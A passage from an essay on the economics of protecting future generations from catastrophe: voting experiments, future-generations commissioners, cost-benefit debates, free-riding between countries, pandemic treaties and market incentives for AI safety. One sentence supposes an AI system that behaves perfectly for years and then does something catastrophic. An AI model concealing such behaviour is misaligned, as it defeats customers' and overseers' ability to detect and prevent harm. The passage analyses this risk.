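Milinski called the result a disaster. But with oak trees as the reward, the benefit both came decades later and went to other people. A player who paid an equal share of €20 to secure €45 in cash made a profit, while one who paid €20 towards oak trees got no money back. Impatience alone therefore cannot explain why every oak-tree group failed.

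Those groups gave about €9.50 per person, nearly half of what they needed, and one group raised €116, according to Edge's *DELAYED GRATIFICATION HURTS CLIMATE CHANGE COOPERATION*. Many players were willing to pay something for strangers in the future, but because the target was all-or-nothing, the group that raised €116 bought no more trees than a group that raised nothing.

### A speaker for people who are not there

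A different approach is to have someone speak for future people in the discussion. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Japan as the first to show that this could work. Researchers at Kochi University of Technology arranged 180 students in chains of five generations, with three students in each generation. Each trio had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money. The first trio could share 3,600 yen, which would cut both of the next trio's options by 900 yen, or share 2,700 yen and leave those options unchanged.

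Ordinary trios made the sustainable choice 28 percent of the time (7 of 25). In other chains, one student in each trio had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later trios, though that student's own pay still depended on the trio's choice. These trios made the sustainable choice 60 percent of the time (21 of 35). The experiment was small, with only 12 chains, and each trio could read the earlier choices in its chain on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent.

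Results elsewhere are mixed. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) report in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* that having someone speak for future generations did not help when tried with the general public in Bangladesh. Kuo and colleagues say that in research there, it worked in rural areas but hardly at all in cities.

Before people made their choices, Shahen and colleagues asked them to imagine belonging to the next generation and to state what they would want the present one to do. Sustainable choices rose from 33.7 to 44.5 percent. However, the 3,492 choices came from only 97 people. In a test that counted each person once, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

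The newest of these studies was about a real policy. Kuo and colleagues surveyed 950 people in Taiwan and had half of them write about life in the future before choosing between climate policies. The writing exercise raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 percent, but nobody in the survey had to pay the tax. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in which a similar exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

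How much people will sacrifice for future people also depends on who those people are. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, experimenters grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the players gave up more for future members of their own group than for outsiders. If taste in paintings is enough to create favouritism, nationality probably matters at least as much, and most of the people a country protects from extinction are foreigners.

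### What a game for a dollar can say about extinction

Players in the original voting game earned 50 cents for taking part and at most a dollar more. Hauser and colleagues cite studies in which online players were about as generous as laboratory players with roughly ten times as much at stake. But Shahen and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which one person divides money with a stranger, which found that people gave less as the sum grew. Even the larger sums in this research are tiny compared with a tax rise. The games are therefore better evidence of how a rule changes people's choices than of how much voters would pay.

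The harm in the games also differs from the harm of extinction. When a group emptied the pool, the next five people still existed and still collected 50 cents, losing only a bonus. Even someone with a strict person-affecting view would have the same reason as anyone else to leave them something. The games therefore measure concern for people who will exist anyway, which is the less controversial part of what we might owe the future.

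The games understate voters' reason to protect the future, because players lost nothing by ruining it, whereas extinction would kill the voters too. But the games also make success look too certain. Every player knew that holding back would work if enough others did the same, while voters who pay for AI safety research can't be sure it will work even if enough others pay.

### Commissioners, committees and a declaration

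Most institutions created to represent future generations have been much weaker than a binding vote. Israel's came closest to having a veto. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. The commissioner could demand information from ministries, give opinions on bills, and delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion. Members of the Knesset came to resent the cost and the interference. When Shoham's term ended in 2006 they appointed no successor, and they later abolished the post.

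Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate environmental complaints and take part in court cases. A reorganisation in 2012 turned the job into a deputy's post under the general human rights ombudsman, with less independence. The post has still had some influence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit. The deputy ombudsman had opposed the law, although the country's president brought the case.

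Finland's Committee for the Future dates from 1993 and has 17 members of parliament. It rarely handles bills, and its main formal task is to reply to the report on the future that each government sends to parliament. It also studies new technology. The committee has helped make the report a routine part of Finnish politics, but it is hard to name a law that it changed. It has published essays on "black swans" (rare events with enormous effects), which is about as close as any of these national bodies has come to addressing extinction.

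Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review those bodies and publish recommendations, which they must respond to but don't have to follow. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. It is unclear how much Howe influenced the decision, since the first minister gave the cost and the environmental damage as reasons.

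The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Unlike most national laws on future generations, the pact warns of "catastrophic and existential risks". But the declaration is not binding, and governments do not plan to review it fully until 2028. They only took note of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations, and did not create the permanent forum that the Secretary-General had suggested. It is hard to identify any national decision that the declaration has changed.

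None of these bodies appears to have changed a decision about engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or advanced AI. They have mostly worked on the environment, planning and public services, where the damage is familiar and local people complain about it. The Israeli and Hungarian cases also suggest that these offices are politically vulnerable, since a parliament can weaken or abolish one that obstructs it, and future generations cannot vote against that parliament.

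### Stronger proposals, and who would check them

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose that governments publish assessments of how major laws would affect posterity and set up research institutes to study the long term. They also propose assemblies of randomly chosen citizens with a mandate to consider future generations. Their most ambitious proposal is a separate house of the legislature to represent people who are not yet born.

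A house with real power would fix the weakness of the Welsh and Finnish models, but it would also make it more important to know whether its members were doing their job. People living in 2200 can't complain to a representative who neglects them now, as a town's residents can to their member of parliament. Two representatives could also claim future people's support for opposite policies. One might oppose a motorway because future people will want a stable climate, while another supports it because they will want to inherit a richer country.

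*Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* compares future generations with young children, animals and people with severe cognitive impairments, and argues that some kind of proxy is unavoidable for all of them. It distinguishes proxies close to the individual they speak for from neutral experts who forecast what a whole group will need. A parent knows things about a child that no official does, but nobody is close to a person who will be born in 2200. Future generations would therefore have to rely on experts, and living people would have to decide which experts to trust.

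The experiments give some reason to worry that representatives would not protect future generations. In the Japanese study, 10 of the 33 speakers with classifiable final opinions ended up favouring the selfish option, despite their instructions. They earned more if they failed the people they represented. Balmford and colleagues also note that cooperation can fall when elected representatives decide for a group, so the success of direct voting may not carry over to a house of delegates.

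One possible check on representatives is to have a panel judge their work thirty years later and set their pensions accordingly. This might work for forests or public debt, where a later panel can see the results. It works badly for extinction, because a panel can meet only if humanity has survived. A representative who let a 5 percent risk rise to 10 percent would still have a 90 percent chance of facing a panel that saw no catastrophe. The panel would have to judge the decisions on the evidence available when they were made, which experts can do without waiting thirty years.

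### How far can a government go beyond its voters?

Shulman and Thornley think that a government should not let concern for the unborn override what living citizens are willing to pay. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, they consider a government that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Such a government could justify paying scientists large salaries to stay out of risky research, or building underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would throw the government out. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and sustain it.

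Shulman and Thornley's alternative allows cost-benefit analysis to count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, as well as what they would pay for their own safety. The US Justice Department has already done this. When it assessed rules on access for disabled people, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley say this is enough to build extensive refuges, which would save few people alive today but could allow humanity to recover after a catastrophe.

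On this view, people who care about the distant future should try to raise that $5 by persuasion. A survey that Shulman and Thornley cite offers some evidence that they could. In it, 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These are moral judgments, though, and do not show that anyone would pay more tax.

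Shulman and Thornley also argue that going beyond this budget would achieve little. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping and infecting more than a thousand people, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of ending in an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. But if a monitoring network has already halved the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe, the same laboratories would reduce it by only a quarter of a point. Since a government would buy the best measures first, later ones would have less risk left to remove.

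Ord denied that appealing to future generations is undemocratic. Voters elect leaders to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and they often admire leaders who see something before the public does and then win people over. Ord's example was the ending of slavery. He also pointed out that governments routinely adopt small safety rules that fail a cost-benefit test, and nobody calls those rules undemocratic.

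Ord also did not accept that caring about future generations leads to extreme sacrifice. People who think that everyone alive matters equally, wherever they were born, do not usually conclude that a government may take almost everything from its citizens to help foreigners. They can accept similar limits on what people today owe future generations. In his 2020 book, Ord suggested raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, and perhaps to 1 percent of world income in the long run.

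Ord also calculated how much weaker the case based on citizens' own safety is in a smaller country. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and Ord put the value its government places on a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same measures would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. Ord thought that cost-effectiveness arguments influence civil servants but don't motivate voters and politicians, whereas an appeal to future generations can.

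Thornley conceded much of this. He agreed that campaigners may use arguments about future generations, and said that the objection applies only to policies that cost far more than citizens would be willing to pay, both as a multiple and in absolute terms. In his view, a $10 million programme that saves too few lives is merely inefficient. But he maintained that imposing heavy burdens for tiny reductions in risk would be wrong as well as impractical.

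The two sides differ little in practice, because no government has yet spent enough for the gap between their figures to matter. Shulman and Thornley's list would cost the United States about $40 billion a year, a little over 0.1 percent of its income, while Ord's figure is 1 percent. They still disagree about what a leader may do when persuasion fails. The example of slavery supports Ord less than it seems to, because enslaved people were alive, suffering and able to say so, while a voter with a person-affecting view can deny that extinction would wrong the people it prevents from existing. A programme to guard against engineered pandemics would also need the support of later voters, since it has to survive every election for as long as the danger lasts, whereas a leader can free people with one law.

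## Free-riding between countries

Even if a country gave future generations full weight, the rest of the world would share the benefits of its precautions. If a wastewater network in Ohio detects an engineered virus early, it also protects people in Lagos and Osaka, whose governments paid nothing for it. Those governments may well leave the expense to the United States.

### What countries spend when each decides alone

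Suppose n identical countries face the same danger. Each would lose L in a catastrophe, and the probability of the catastrophe, p(M), falls as their combined spending M rises. A government that counts only its own citizens keeps spending until another dollar cuts its own expected loss by exactly a dollar:

−p′(M) × L = 1

The same dollar cuts the expected loss of every other country by just as much. The world as a whole therefore gains from more spending until

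n × (−p′(M) × L) = 1

This is the levee problem again, and the economist Paul Samuelson published the general rule for it in 1954.

The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect. In Parson's formula, P = kM^(−α), P is the risk, M is total spending and α measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. With this formula, the best total for n countries together is n^(1/(1+α)) times what they spend when each decides alone. For ten countries, that is about eight times as much if α is 0.1 and about three times if α is 1.

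Suppose ten countries would each lose $100 trillion, α is 1, and combined spending of $10 billion holds the risk at 1 in 10,000. Deciding alone, each country spends $1 billion, which adds up to that $10 billion, and still has an expected loss of $10 billion. If each spent $3.16 billion instead, the risk would fall to about 1 in 32,000. Each country's total cost, spending plus expected loss, would drop from $11 billion to $6.3 billion.

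Every country gains from this deal but also has an incentive to break it. A country that quietly pays $1 billion less than it promised saves that amount, while its own expected loss rises by only about $0.1 billion. The other nine countries' expected losses rise by about $0.9 billion in total.

Economists compare such situations to the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which players who pursue their own interests all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Scott Barrett (1999) stresses that countries with no authority above them may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all, and that they will not cooperate if they play only once. Governments deal with one another year after year, so they can punish a country that cheats by withholding their own payments. But when the risk is extinction, withholding payments also endangers the country that does it.

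### Why large countries carry small ones

When one country does more, others may do less. Suppose one of the ten raises its spending from $1 billion to $3 billion, bringing the combined total to $12 billion. At that level, another dollar is worth only about 70 cents to any single country. The other nine therefore cut their spending by $2 billion between them, which returns the total to $10 billion and leaves the world no safer than before.

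In practice the offset would be smaller. Governments rarely watch each other's safety budgets that closely, and a country that saves money this way may spend part of it on safety. A government that spends almost nothing on a danger also has little to cut. For AI and engineered viruses, generous American spending is more likely to keep other countries from starting to spend than to make them cut back.

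Differences in size make the imbalance worse. If one of the ten countries had three times as much to lose as each of the others, it would want a total of about $17.3 billion. At that level another dollar is worth only 33 cents to each small country, so the large one pays for everything. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument about NATO in 1966 and found that its larger members tended to spend a bigger share of their national income on defence.

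The United States earns about a quarter of the world's income. If the money value of survival is proportional to income, a dollar of American mitigation is worth about four times as much to the world as to Americans. For Britain, the ratio is about thirty. Weighting by population instead of income raises the American ratio to about 24, because one in 24 of the world's people is American.

### What the American list is worth to Britain

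Ord's calculation for Britain shows how much a country's size affects its return from paying for safety. On their cautious figures, Shulman and Thornley find that their list of measures would bring the United States benefits worth about 1.6 times the cost. If the list is worth a twenty-fifth as much to Britain, as Ord estimated, the British benefits would be only about 0.06 times the cost. On the less cautious figures, the benefits are about 20 times the cost for the United States and about 0.8 times for Britain, so Britain still should not pay for the list alone.

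The lower ratio slightly understates the British return. Ord put the value that the British government places on a life at about £2 million. That is about a fifth of the $11.8 million that American transport officials normally use, but more than a third of the $7 million used in the cautious calculation. Allowing for this raises the British return to about 0.12, which is still far below break-even.

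A smaller programme would not help either, because spending a tenth as much to remove a tenth as much risk would give the same ratio of benefits to costs. Britain gets a better return from measures that benefit people in Britain, such as protective equipment in its hospitals, which protects British patients whether or not it also helps people elsewhere.

Thornley replied that the cautious figures understate the benefits, and that countries unable to justify a measure alone could share its cost. On the cautious figures, the $1 trillion measure that Shulman and Thornley would leave to a coalition is worth $646 billion to the United States, so other countries would have to pay the remaining $354 billion. The measure is worth between $26 billion and about $47 billion to Britain, depending on which of the two ratios is used. The United States would therefore need between eight and fourteen partners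 with as much at stake as Britain, each paying the full amount the measure was worth to it. Each partner would be better off not contributing if the others went ahead without it.

Ord pointed out that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when everyone would gain. He argued that if the cost-benefit case depends on them, it becomes harder to claim that governments need no other argument. Thornley admitted that he did not know how often international agreements succeed, but took some hope from the treaty that saved the ozone layer.

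A government can also narrow the gap by counting effects on people in other countries when it weighs costs and benefits. Under President Biden, American agencies included harm to other countries in the *social cost of carbon*, their estimate of the damage done by carbon dioxide emissions. Shulman and Thornley note that this changed the balance of costs and benefits for rules on power plants and car fuel efficiency. This required no treaty, but a later government can reverse it.

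### How efforts add up

The calculation for ten countries assumes that a dollar does the same good whoever spends it. Economists usually made the same assumption about public goods until Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual efforts can combine in other ways. Write xᵢ for the effort of country i and X for the protection that everyone enjoys:

| How efforts combine | Protection X | Example | Incentive to free-ride |
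|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Strong |
| Weakest link | The smallest xᵢ | Eradicating a disease | Weaker |
| Best single effort | The largest xᵢ | Deflecting an asteroid | Strongest |

When protection is only as strong as its weakest link, no country can leave the work to others. If countries are identical, raising the smallest effort by one unit costs each of them a dollar and benefits each of them equally, so n appears on both sides of Samuelson's condition and cancels out. A selfish government therefore wants the level of protection that is best for the world. But any effort beyond that of the laxest country is wasted, so if every government expects the others to do little, all of them will do little.

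National self-interest can also help provide global public goods, as it did with smallpox. While the virus circulated anywhere, every other country had to keep vaccinating, so rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones get rid of it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* calls the eradication of smallpox perhaps the greatest global public good ever provided.

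Under the best-shot rule, where the largest single effort determines the outcome, one country can do the whole job and any help is redundant, so every country has a reason to wait. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with cases where countries' efforts add up, underprovision is worse under this rule and considerably milder under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest effort determines the outcome.

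Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the lab and found strong support for this ranking. They also observed that people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. That is mildly encouraging, but people can't see a one percent risk the way they can see a flood.

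### Where pandemics and AI fit

Laboratory safety seems at first to be a weakest-link problem. *Cooperate or perish*, an article on the small website Vision of Earth, classifies biological weapons research this way because work in one country could threaten everyone.

The weakest-link rule, under which safety depends only on the least careful country, fits laboratory accidents poorly. Suppose ten countries have laboratories that could start a global pandemic, nine with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and one with a risk of 5 percent. When the risks are small and independent, the total is close to their sum, about 5.9 percent. Halving the risk in the careless country removes 2.5 percentage points. Halving it in all nine careful countries removes only about 0.45 points, but under a weakest-link rule it would remove nothing. Accident risks therefore add up much as emissions do, and countries are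 more tempted to free-ride than they would be under a weakest-link rule.

Deliberate attacks fit the weakest-link model much better, because attackers choose where to strike. If every supplier of synthetic DNA but one screens its orders, a terrorist will try to buy from the one that does not. Designing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses would depend on the best single effort, since one team could do it, but each country would still have to obtain enough doses.

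AI is harder to classify, because people disagree about what would go wrong. If a single uncontrolled system anywhere could kill everyone, restraint is a weakest-link problem, and careful developers in nine countries cannot make up for a reckless one in a tenth. If many systems each pose a small risk, the risks add up as they do for laboratories. If the main danger comes from the first system to reach some level of ability, the leading developer's precautions matter far more than anyone else's.

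Some people hope that the first highly capable AI system, if it is well aligned, could protect the world from dangerous ones built later. AI safety would then depend on the single best effort, and one rich country could sensibly pay for it alone. People who doubt that any system could do this safely will want an agreement that covers every country able to build highly capable systems.

Alignment research also looks like a best single effort, since one team can solve a problem and publish the answer for all. But if the solution makes a system slower or more expensive, some developers may not use it, and protection would then depend on the least careful developer. Rivalry between states makes adoption even harder.

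### When everyone knows how much is enough

Free-riding is less tempting when preventing a disaster takes a known amount of effort. If a group needs €120 and has raised €119, one more euro prevents the disaster, so somebody should be glad to pay it.

Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with the game they later adapted for the oak trees. Each of the six players started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 a round. In this version, if the group raised €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

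A player who pays an equal share gives €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, a player keeps €36 on average when the risk is 10 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €4 when it is 90 percent. A group therefore has a clear financial reason to reach the target only when the risk is 90 percent. Even then, only about half the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version of the game.

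*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, which models the experiment mathematically, notes that people contributed more when the risk was high but that most groups narrowly missed the target. A near miss is the worst way to fail, because the players lose what they contributed and will probably lose the rest of their money too.

Those players knew exactly how much they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied what happens when people do not know. Their 500 students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. For others, a computerised wheel picked it at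 random from a range around 150 after everyone had bought their chips.

Suppose the group is about to buy enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold falls, and one player considers holding back an expensive chip. The player saves €1 but gives up €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. If the range is R chips wide, holding back raises the chance of disaster by 1/R, which costs the player €15/R on average. Buying the chip is therefore in the player's own interest only if

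15/R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8

Even when R is 100, that chip is worth more to the group than its €1 price, because it saves the ten players a combined €1.50 on average and pays out another €0.50. The theory therefore predicts that groups can succeed when the range is 10 chips wide and will fail when it is 20, although cooperation would be worthwhile in both cases.

| Threshold | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
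|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 avoided it for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One lowered the chance of disaster by 7%; the others achieved nothing | 18% |

The results closely match the prediction. Before paying, all the players announced how much they would give, but they reliably kept those promises only when doing so was in their own interest. Governments make similar promises at summits, which suggests that the promises alone will not achieve much.

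Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not have this effect in an earlier experiment by the same pair, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players who know that a threshold exists, but not where, still cooperate more than players who face only gradual damage, according to the summary of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

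For engineered viruses and advanced AI, nobody can say within a factor of ten how much safety work would be enough, or whether any amount would be. Uncertainty that large is well within the range where the groups failed. The comparison is loose, since the students played for a few euros and decided only once, while governments can watch each other and adjust for years. But the gap between each player's interest and the group's does not depend on the sums being small.

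A binding decision can overcome the problem because nobody can opt out of it. Voting did this in the game that Balmford and colleagues ran with an uncertain limit. Countries have no common parliament to bind them, so they have to rely on treaties.

### Two treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country could free-ride on the others' cuts, yet every country eventually joined. Thornley's optimism rests on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's explanation of why this happened. American cost-benefit analysis suggested that the benefits of the cuts to the United States would exceed the costs even if it acted alone, and by more if other countries took part. The treaty therefore required no sacrifice from its most important member.

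The treaty also restricted members' trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. A fund helped poorer members with their costs. Barrett and Dannenberg present the trade restrictions as a model for cases where uncertainty about the threshold makes fear of disaster too weak to make countries cooperate.

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement has been much harder to complete. Member states adopted it in May 2025 but postponed the most contentious part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic data in return for access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. The agreement opens for signature only after member states adopt the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect (PAHO, 2025).

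Negotiators were supposed to present the annex in May 2026. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have ended without a deal. It also reports that the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress in November and that more rounds will follow from January to March. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. At the end of 2026, no country has been able to sign or ratify the agreement.

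Countries are mostly arguing about how to divide the gains. African countries insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must carry equal weight (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Algeria, speaking for them, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience". They propose to keep samples and data under national or regional control, and to open them only to manufacturers that sign both a data agreement and a benefit-sharing contract.

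This demand makes good economic sense. A country that reports a new virus warns everyone else and may face travel bans as a result. A guaranteed share of the vaccines would give it a private reason to provide this public good. But other countries may not be able to withhold the information from a manufacturer that refuses to sign, because a computer file is much harder to stop than a shipment of refrigerant at a border. Some negotiators argue that companies can obtain the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan replied, on behalf of its region, that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access.

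The other large difference is the position of the United States. It had reason to accept the Montreal Protocol even without partners, but UN Geneva (2025) quotes the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., telling the assembly that adopted the Pandemic Agreement that "we're not going to participate in that". Bostrom's worry that strategic bargaining could sink a deal that benefits everyone applies well here. The Pandemic Agreement deals mainly with outbreaks that have already begun, and a treaty to stop people from making dangerous pathogens would have to intervene much more in how countries run their laboratories.

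### Could one rich country simply pay?

If extinction is as bad as it seems, free-riding may not matter much, because one rich country would gain enough from preventing it to justify paying the full cost. *Resources* describes a hypothetical massive asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years. Deflecting it would take one successful effort, and a single country would find it worthwhile to fund that effort alone.

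According to a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, goods that several countries would each gain by providing alone still tend to be in short supply, because their leaders would prefer somebody else to bear the cost.

How serious this is depends on the stakes. Suppose any of n countries could do the job at a cost of C, and success is worth B to each. If they decide independently and each is exactly torn between acting and waiting, the chance that all the others wait must equal C/B. The chance that nobody acts is then:

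(C/B)^(n/(n−1))

With five countries, the chance that none acts is about 56 percent if the benefit is 1.6 times the cost, but only about 2 percent if the benefit is 20 times the cost. Governments can also talk to each other and notice that nobody has started, so for an obvious danger with decades of warning, Resources is probably right.

Spending is less effective when the danger comes from other countries' conduct. The United States can launch a spacecraft without anybody's consent, but it cannot close an unsafe laboratory abroad or switch off a foreign AI system. It could offer to pay other countries to behave better. Shulman and Thornley mention paying other governments large fees to let Americans monitor their water for new pathogens, as an example of what a government might do if it put enormous weight on future generations. But such offers may encourage other countries to wait for payment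 before acting.

Even where one country can act alone, it will spend only as much on prevention as is best for its own citizens, which is less than is best for the world. But the United States does not spend even that much. It pays for most of the world's asteroid defence, as Olson and Zeckhauser's argument implies the largest economy would, but by Chevalier's estimate it spends only a tenth of Jones's benchmark for each American life saved. Her estimate counts only American lives, so free-riding by other countries cannot explain the low figure.

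## Why dangerous capability earns more than defence

Companies do most of the work on advanced AI and much of the work in biotechnology, and they decide what to build largely by what they can charge for. A company that finds a faster way to make DNA can sell the machine to laboratories, but one that finds a better way to spot dangerous DNA orders mostly protects people who aren't its customers, and it can't charge them for that protection.

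Suppose a company can afford one of two projects. These made-up figures are in millions of dollars:

| | More capable AI model | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 100 |
| What customers pay the company | 150 | 30 |
| Further benefit to customers and everyone else | 150 | 970 |
| Expected harm to everyone else | 250 | 0 |
| Company's profit | 50 | −70 |
| Gain to the world, including the company | −50 | 900 |

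The company builds the model and makes $50 million, although the world as a whole ends up $50 million worse off. It turns down the safeguard, which would have left the world $900 million better off.

Leigh also argues, in an Australian Treasury lecture, that the private return on dangerous technologies can exceed the social return once we count the risk. Economists usually worry about the reverse problem, that markets tend to produce too little research of every kind because inventors capture only part of what their customers gain. In the example, the model would be worth building if the expected harm were below $200 million. The criticism is therefore of the mix of research that markets produce, and it depends on how large the harm is.

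A patent on the safeguard would not help much. It would stop rivals from copying the idea, but it would not make the strangers it protects pay for it. If rivals then did without the safeguard, everybody would be less safe.

Safety measures can add costs and even reduce sales, as they do for a DNA supplier that screens its customers. Leigh mentions researchers who spent six months and about $100,000 assembling horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered. The suppliers made money by filling the order.

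### How risk can rise while defence grows

In Leigh's risk function, p depends on capability A and defence D. As both change over time, the risk changes by

dp/dt = (∂p/∂A)(dA/dt) + (∂p/∂D)(dD/dt)

Growth in dangerous capability raises risk, and growth in defence lowers it. Risk rises overall whenever the first effect is larger, however fast the defence budget is growing.

Suppose the risk is p = kA/√D, where A is dangerous capability, D is defence and k is a constant. Doubling capability then doubles the risk, and bringing the risk back down takes four times as much defence. If capability grows by 50 percent a year and defence by 60 percent, after five years capability is 7.6 times as large, defence is 10.5 times as large, and the risk is 2.3 times as high. Defence would have to grow by 125 percent a year to hold the risk steady.

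With p = kA/D, the same growth rates would lower the risk. Nobody has measured which formula is closer to the truth for AI or biology, so we can't infer from a growing safety budget that we are getting safer, or from a small one alone, such as current spending on AI safety, that the risk is rising.

### Safety that customers buy

Car buyers will pay extra for airbags, which protect the people in the car, but few would have paid extra for catalytic converters, which clean the air for everybody else, so governments had to require the converters.

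AI companies sell models with some safeguards that protect the customer and others that protect the public. A bank will pay for a chatbot that gets its facts right and keeps account details private. The bank gains nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger design a virus, and a biologist might switch to another company if the model refuses to answer innocent questions.

The two kinds overlap, but customers can pay only for behaviour they can observe. They will soon stop using a system that deletes their files once a month, but they will keep using one that behaves perfectly for years until it does something catastrophic, when leaving can no longer prevent the harm.

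Some companies do pay for protection that their customers never asked for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of more capable models. Reputation, the threat of lawsuits or regulation, and the convictions of staff could all explain this, so companies do capture some return on such safety measures.

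But most of these measures are voluntary, and there is no established procedure for checking a company's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Bengio and colleagues also list market failures as an obstacle to managing AI risk, because much of the harm falls on third parties and speed conflicts with safety.

### Who pays for safety along the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety that businesses have a reason to buy. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays the penalty.

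The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, each agency decides how much training to add, and the agencies compete for customers. Training costs λ per unit, and accidents add b/N^β to an agency's costs for each sale, where N is the effective amount of training. An agency that trains its own model aims for

N = (βbS/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where S measures how much profit the agency loses when its costs rise.

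Tsoy compares the result with two benchmarks. The first is the level of safety that would maximise the combined profits of the provider and all the agencies. The second is the level that would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which adds consumers' benefit from what they buy to those profits but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

Agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Taking those customers is profitable for the agency but doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. If five agencies sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, the formulas imply that each aims for about 53 percent more safety than would maximise joint profit, but about 3 percent less than would maximise market welfare. If their products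 are closer substitutes, at 0.8, each aims for about 9 percent more safety than would maximise market welfare.

The provider has the opposite problem. Its training makes the model safer for all five agencies, but it gets only part of the gain in bargaining. For example, it might charge a flat subscription and capture half of the gain. The benefit of its general training data to the agencies might rise with the square root of the quantity, so that each addition helps less. While the agencies are also training the model, the provider would then supply only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit.

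In that case the underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the final products less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. Each agency pays separately for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. Total safety depends on the provider only when it trains so much that the agencies add nothing, and then it may invest either too little or too much.

Regulation raises safety in the model when it demands more than companies already do:

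- A minimum standard for the finished chatbots makes agencies invest more, and the provider at least as much as before.
- A minimum standard for the provider may lead agencies to cut back, but never by enough to lower total safety.
- Fines make accidents more expensive, so companies try harder to avoid them.
- Subsidies lower the price of training.

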